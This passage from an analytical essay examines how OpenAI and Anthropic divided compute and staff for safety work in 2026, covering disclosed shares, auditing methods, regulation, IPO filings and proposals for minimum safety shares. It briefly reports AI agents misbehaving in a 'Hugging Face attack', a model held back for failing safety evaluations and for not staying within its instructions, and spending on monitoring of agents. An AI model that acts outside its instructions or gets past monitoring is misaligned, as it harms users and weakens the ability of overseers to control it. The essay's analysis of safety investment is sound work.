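| Anthropic: about 6% to safety | Compute used for AI R&D | 13–20 July | Soni, Mint | Alignment research, mixed with evaluations |
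| Anthropic: about 12% to safety | Compute used for R&D that AI carries out | 13–20 July | Infobae, Business Today | Alignment research, mixed with evaluations |
| OpenAI: about 20% added | Compute cost of the monitored work | 18 August | Constantin | Monitoring |
| OpenAI: 5–10% moved from training to safety | All compute or training compute | 2026 | Chen, to MIT Technology Review | Unclear |
| Anthropic: about 150 product engineers, on loan | Staff total unknown | Reported 1 September | Axios | Security, with reliability and privacy |
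| Anthropic: dozens of technical staff | Staff total unknown | Before 30 November | Mathur | Unclear, four kinds together |
| Anthropic: more than 100 further staff | Staff total unknown | From 30 November | Mathur | Unclear, four kinds together |

The staff rows can't be added into a reliable total, because many of the 150 engineers may have gone back to product work and the "dozens" could include pre-training researchers who had already switched in August.

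Only the two rows from Anthropic's July week clearly include long-term alignment research, and they predate every transfer in the table. Only one compute figure and one staff figure from after the Hugging Face attack can be clearly categorized. The compute figure covers monitoring, and the staff figure covers security.

### Who can check the figures

Every number in the table comes from the company it describes. Anthropic has gone furthest towards letting others check. It plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, to track the compute shares, verify safety practices and report incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that work with them had begun by the end of November. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Altman promised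 in September that OpenAI would also take in independent evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI had four outside assessors in November.

Access of this kind would make the 6% fairly easy to audit. An evaluator could draw 1,000 chip-hours at random from the logs for the week, look up which job each one belonged to and classify the jobs without seeing the company's labels. If the true share were 6%, the result would usually fall within about 1.5 percentage points of it:

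$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

The evaluators would probably disagree with the company, and with each other, about dual-purpose jobs by more than that. But they could publish the figure under both rules, which would be more informative than one conservative number. They would need the allocations from before and after the move to check Chen's claim, and the bills for the monitors and the monitored jobs to check OpenAI's surcharge. If four assessors spend their time judging whether a model is safe to release, they may never look at any of these.

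In the autumn, researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic had the analysis of possible bottlenecks redacted. It also quotes METR as saying that the public version left out some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk. Some redaction is reasonable when a report describes a company's secrets, but the share of resources devoted to safety reveals much less about how to build a model, so there is little excuse for redacting it.

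The industry also has no standard way to make these measurements. Anthropic acknowledged this, though it argued that other developers could publish comparable figures. It also saw a risk in using AI systems to rate work that AI produced. Until companies agree on definitions, even honest evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic could confirm figures that mean different things. Researchers who study the automation of AI development have proposed also tracking how staff divide their time, which would capture safety work that uses little compute.

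No law in force appears to require companies to publish these shares. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. It sets no rule about how much compute or staff goes to safety. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute they used for training, but they keep that record for regulators, and it doesn't separate safety from other work. Anthropic went public on 19 November, so it now has to report its total research and development spending to investors, but not how much of it goes to safety.

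Anthropic and other large developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, committing to police themselves. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposes. His outline for legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. None would require companies to publish what they spend on safety, although the embedded evaluators would be able to find out.

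## What the shifts show about commercial priorities

The 2026 disclosures show that companies moved compute and staff around, but not why. The usual explanation for how they treat long-term alignment research is commercial, and it has four steps:

1. Customers pay for behaviour they can see, such as useful answers and sensible refusals.
2. Companies in close competition fund the work that brings in money.
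3. Long-term alignment research brings in little money now.
4. So when chips or staff are short, long-term alignment research loses them first.

Each step sounds right, and each has a serious problem.

### Objections to each step

Business customers care about some things they can't see, such as what an AI agent with access to their accounts will do in situations nobody has tested. Amodei has long argued that this helps Anthropic. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. In his November 2026 essay, he describes a similar effect in hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that customers sometimes have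 the same influence.

Customers can't inspect a model's alignment before they buy, so they rely on reputation and news of accidents. That gives companies a reason to look trustworthy, which may or may not require long-term research. Customers also dislike waiting. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges to slow down had unsettled some of the start-ups that buy from them.

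The second step leaves out cases where companies have spent money against their commercial interest. OpenAI made its 2023 pledge for research that had no customers. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog that is very critical of the company. He has also listed strict filters on biological questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He was replying to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had listed cases where Anthropic chose speed, including $500 billion of computing deals and heavy internal spending on faster AI research. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, sets out both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He accepts that the company gave up a good deal through the choices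 Amodei lists, but he thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases.

Another item on Calvin's list is the best evidence for the second step. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, gave competition as the reason, telling Time that such one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, 2026). He also argued that one company pausing while the rest sprint doesn't make the world safer. That may well be true, in which case the change was both convenient and defensible, and outsiders can't tell whether convenience or the safety argument mattered more.

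The second step also becomes untestable if "brings in money" is defined too loosely. Leike called the Superalignment team a retention tool, and if keeping good researchers counts as bringing in money, almost any spending on safety fits the argument. For the step to be testable, the phrase has to mean revenue within a year or two.

The history of RLHF already counts against the third step, and events in 2026 raised a stronger objection, which is that a company may be unable to sell a model it can't control. In late September OpenAI held back a new model after the model did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the newspaper that the immediate question for investors was what "model misbehavior" meant for the companies'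 ability to scale.

Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar point. In an essay of 6 September, quoted in *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If he is right, a company now needs alignment research to release its next model. But that gives it a reason to fund alignment work only on the next model or two. A company that neglected research on systems several generations away would probably sell just as much next year.

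The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the other steps either, because closing a small team frees little compute. If customers use half of a company's chips and their demand rises by a tenth, the company must find another 5% of its compute to serve them. Closing a team that uses 2% would cover less than half of that, while trimming a large training run could cover all of it. Chen said the compute OpenAI needed for safety in 2026 came from training.

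Managers, however, usually consider one request at a time and tend to favor requests tied to revenue. The "flex" requests that OpenAI refused in 2023 and 2024 fit that pattern. The argument therefore applies better to requests for more chips than to which team a company closes first.

### What a delay costs Anthropic

Anthropic's IPO prospectus gives the clearest public account of the pressure not to slow down. Reuters saw a draft in September, and Anthropic filed a public version on 26 October. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company said new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

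Anthropic told investors that safety work was "resource-intensive", that it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety, and that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. It also said it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI. It didn't disclose how much it spent on safety research. Tech Trenches reports that in the public version, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue.

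According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter.

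These figures allow a rough estimate of what the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model might cost. If revenue grows by 45% every 13 weeks, then in six weeks it grows by a factor of

$$1.45^{6/13} \approx 1.19$$

If all of that growth came from new models, and every later model also arrived six weeks late, revenue at any given time would be about 16% lower than without the delays. In a quarter like the third, that is about $2.6 billion.

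This estimate is probably too high, because customers keep adopting existing models and Anthropic can improve and release models without pre-training a new one. It launched Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. But the estimate leaves out customers who switch to a rival and stay there. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times. Mathur reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

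Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the announcement. The delay also wasn't entirely news, because Anthropic had said in its October filing that it had recently put off pre-training a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft.

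A prospectus is slightly odd evidence because lawyers write the risk section partly to protect the company from lawsuits. They list every risk they can think of, so a warning that safety might slow Anthropic down doesn't prove that managers chose speed. Mowshowitz thinks the filing has the opposite bias, and that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety to sound like a normal company. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down further only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. On his reading, Anthropic described almost exactly the pressure in the second step of the commercial argument, and told investors that it expects to respond to it.

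### Four other explanations

Most of the evidence for the commercial argument comes from OpenAI between 2023 and 2025, and at least four other explanations fit some of the same events.

One possible explanation for the Superalignment team's small share of computing power is that chips were short for everyone. OpenAI's chief financial officer believes the company would have grown faster with more capacity, so other teams may have had requests refused as well. A shortage explains why OpenAI had to set priorities, but not why a team publicly promised a fifth of its computing power ended up with one or two per cent. If the shortage were the only cause, OpenAI would have refused the Superalignment team about as often as it refused other research teams, but nobody has published the refusal rates.

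A second explanation is that OpenAI's leaders disagreed with the team about research. Altman and Brockman wrote that they wanted tight feedback loops and rigorous testing, and one might reasonably think that studying existing models teaches more than preparing for hypothetical ones. Shah's team at Google DeepMind takes a similar view and still exists. But the same approach also helps to sell products, so research taste and commercial interest favour the same choices. It would be easier to tell the two motives apart if OpenAI had backed a different long-term programme that was equally useless to customers, but there is no public sign that it did.

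The board crisis best explains the timing, because most of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute worsened afterward. But OpenAI hadn't reserved the promised compute before the crisis, and it later closed teams that had nothing to do with the crisis.

Finally, OpenAI may have moved the work rather than cut it. This is compatible with the other explanations, because a company can reassign people for any of those reasons. It is also the easiest explanation for OpenAI to prove, because the company could publish what the reassigned staff went on to do.

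| Explanation | What one would expect if it were true | Evidence that fits | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Research without customers loses chips and staff, while product safety keeps pace with sales | Refused requests, old chips, new protections for users | The 2023 pledge itself; Microsoft and Meta closed teams that worked on products |
| Chips were short for everyone | Similar refusal rates for all research teams, with relief as capacity grows | OpenAI's finance chief describes lost growth | The team got a small fraction of what OpenAI had promised |
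| Disagreement about research | Compute goes to other long-term approaches | Leaders' stated preference for testing real models | Murati reportedly objected to the promise as unrealistic, not to the research |
| Broken trust after the board crisis | Treatment worsens after November 2023, mainly for people close to Sutskever | Five of six sources date the decline to then | One source dates the shortage earlier; OpenAI closed unrelated teams later |
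| Work moved, not cut | The same people continue the same projects elsewhere | Reassigned staff; OpenAI still has an alignment team | About 14 of 30 AGI safety staff had left by August 2024 |

The Superalignment team's trouble getting chips most likely had three causes. Chips were scarce, so managers had to choose who got them. Customer work had an obvious claim, and after November the team had nobody powerful enough to argue against it. The public evidence can't show how the team would have fared if Sutskever had stayed.

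### Product teams that companies cut anyway

Microsoft's ethics and society team and Meta's Responsible AI team both worked on current products. If the simple version of the argument were right, that should have protected them.

The argument can still hold if its first step covers only behaviour that matters to the paying customer. A filter that stops a chatbot from insulting its user protects the customer, but the filter Microsoft's team proposed, which stops it from imitating a living painter, protects the painter and annoys the customer. Long-term alignment research is then commercially the same kind of work as protecting third parties, because the people who benefit from it are mostly in the future and aren't paying either.

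An argument revised after a counterexample is a bit suspicious, so it should also fit another case. It fits xAI, since Grok's image tools mostly harmed people who weren't using them and Grok's downloads rose anyway. But one more case is weak support, and the reorganisations at Microsoft and Meta may have had ordinary causes.

### The shift after the Hugging Face attack

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic moved compute and staff towards safety, paused some training and delayed models. This could mean that their priorities changed, or that their priorities stayed the same and unsafe agents had started to cost them money.

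If the companies' priorities had changed, we would expect long-term research to have gained resources along with security, the effort to outlast the incidents, and the companies to have made some sacrifices that no customer or regulator was asking for. If not, we would expect resources to have gone to whatever had just failed in public.

Most of the transfers whose purpose is known went to security and monitoring, the two areas where the agents had embarrassed the companies. Anthropic's 150 engineers were on loan, and the company kept releasing products. Tech Trenches notes that Opus 5.5 appeared ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. According to the blog, Anthropic delayed a training run that nobody outside could see and the general release of some newer models, which it is holding back until its misuse filters improve, but the products that bring in money this quarter came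 out on time.

OpenAI's behaviour was also hard to reconcile with its statements. On the day Pachocki published his warning, three days after releasing its new flagship model, the company released figures showing that its research organisation used 3.1 days of agents' work for each day of human work. Constantin reports that the median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The passages Constantin quotes show that research was speeding up while Pachocki called for "extreme caution". They don't include the share of the agents' work that was on safety, so they can't show that the company was ignoring its chief scientist.

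Some evidence suggests a real change. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the November delay. However, Anthropic's stated reasons included protecting its weights, whose theft would be a commercial disaster as well as a danger. OpenAI visibly gave up more when it held back a finished model, and it also put off its stock market listing while it continued its safety work, according to Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Altman wrote that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and monitoring "have significant costs", that slowing down would be worth it, and that competition with other countries couldn't justify recklessness. But releasing a model that didn't stay within its instructions, two months after the Hugging Face attack, would also have been a bad business decision.

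Mythos fits least well with the view that companies' incentives have not changed. Anthropic held it back from February, months before the July attack, and by Amodei's account gave up much of its lead by doing so. That suggests at least one company will sacrifice a large advantage to prevent a harm before it happens. But the danger with Mythos was misuse by other people, which is closer to product safety and dangerous-capability evaluation than to long-term alignment.

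Some critics think slowing down is itself a commercial strategy. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, objected that under Amodei's plan a few powerful labs in one country would agree on standards and on how fast the technology should advance. Tech Trenches similarly objects that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford testing and waiting periods that a smaller one can't. The critics could be right even if Amodei is sincere, because a rule can make AI safer and still help the companies that are already ahead.

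Others think the shift is sincere but much too small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks this would require an international agreement, because America's lead over China is much shorter than that. His group, the AI Futures Project, doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI systems. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard the problem is.

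David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports published with each major OpenAI launch, resigned in the autumn, after the pauses and the new monitoring. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the answer lies deeper than particular rules or laws, in their culture. Mowshowitz stresses that Robinson isn't especially worried about human extinction. Robinson was well placed to observe product safety, and if he saw no adequate change, a change in the priority of long-term research seems even less likely.

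Overall, the companies seem to have the same commercial incentive as before, but it now applies to a new kind of failure. A misaligned agent was hypothetical in 2023, but by late 2026 it could stop a product launch, which is why some alignment work now has commercial support that it lacked before.

### How large the share should be

The claim that companies spend too little on safety implies some idea of the right amount. In the best-known proposal, from 2024, deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues called for at least a third of AI R&D budgets to go to safety. That figure is hard to derive, and it covers safety in general, so a company could meet it with content filters and evaluations alone.

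Later proposals deal with compute and are more specific about what companies should cut. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to log every workload and the chip-hours it used, and to publish how the total divides. In their illustration, a slowdown reduces capability research from 66% of compute to 20%, with 51% going to customers and 29% to everything else, including safety. They admit that companies could cheat a simple version of this system, and estimate that stricter auditing would keep the error to about 6%. If they mean six percentage points, the error would be small compared with the reduction in capability research but as large as the entire safety share of research compute that Anthropic reported in July. An auditor using this method could therefore verify a slowdown much more easily than a modest increase in alignment research.

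The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of compute for both customers and safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to try to determine who should give up the chips for these shares. In the model, a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator wants to minimise the chance of catastrophe, but limits how much service customers can lose and how long any capability can be delayed.

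Taking chips from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but the world also spends longer at each dangerous level. Customers also wait longer for better models. So if finishing frontier development would improve their service enough, taking chips directly from customers now harms them less. In the baseline case, with most of the extra safety work done early, taking chips from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research.

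Those percentages depend on the assumed starting risks and on how well safety research works, which nobody knows, so they are more useful for comparing policies than for forecasting. The comparison is still awkward for the companies, because taking chips from customers is the option that costs them revenue immediately, and presumably the one OpenAI's finance chief would like least. Gan also finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability. OpenAI's idea of promising a fifth in advance was therefore defensible in principle. The exception would be RLHF, where a fixed share could speed up the race.

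A common reply to such targets is that some alignment work needs people more than chips, as Anthropic said of its own 6%. That is correct, but counting spending on people still leaves a company well short of a third of its R&D budget. Computing made up about 58% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, $7.33 billion out of $12.65 billion. Suppose a company's R&D budget has a similar split, with 60% for compute and 40% for people and everything else. If safety gets 6% of the compute and 30% of the rest, it gets just under 16% of the whole budget (3.6 points plus 12). To reach a third with the same compute, safety would need about three quarters of the non-compute budget.

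There may also be too few good alignment researchers to hire, and a company that pays more for them might only take them from universities or other companies' safety teams. In 2023 Leike proposed automating the research so that compute could replace people. The more of this work AI systems can do, the less a shortage of researchers can explain how companies divide their resources. At Anthropic, safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research is already twice its overall share.
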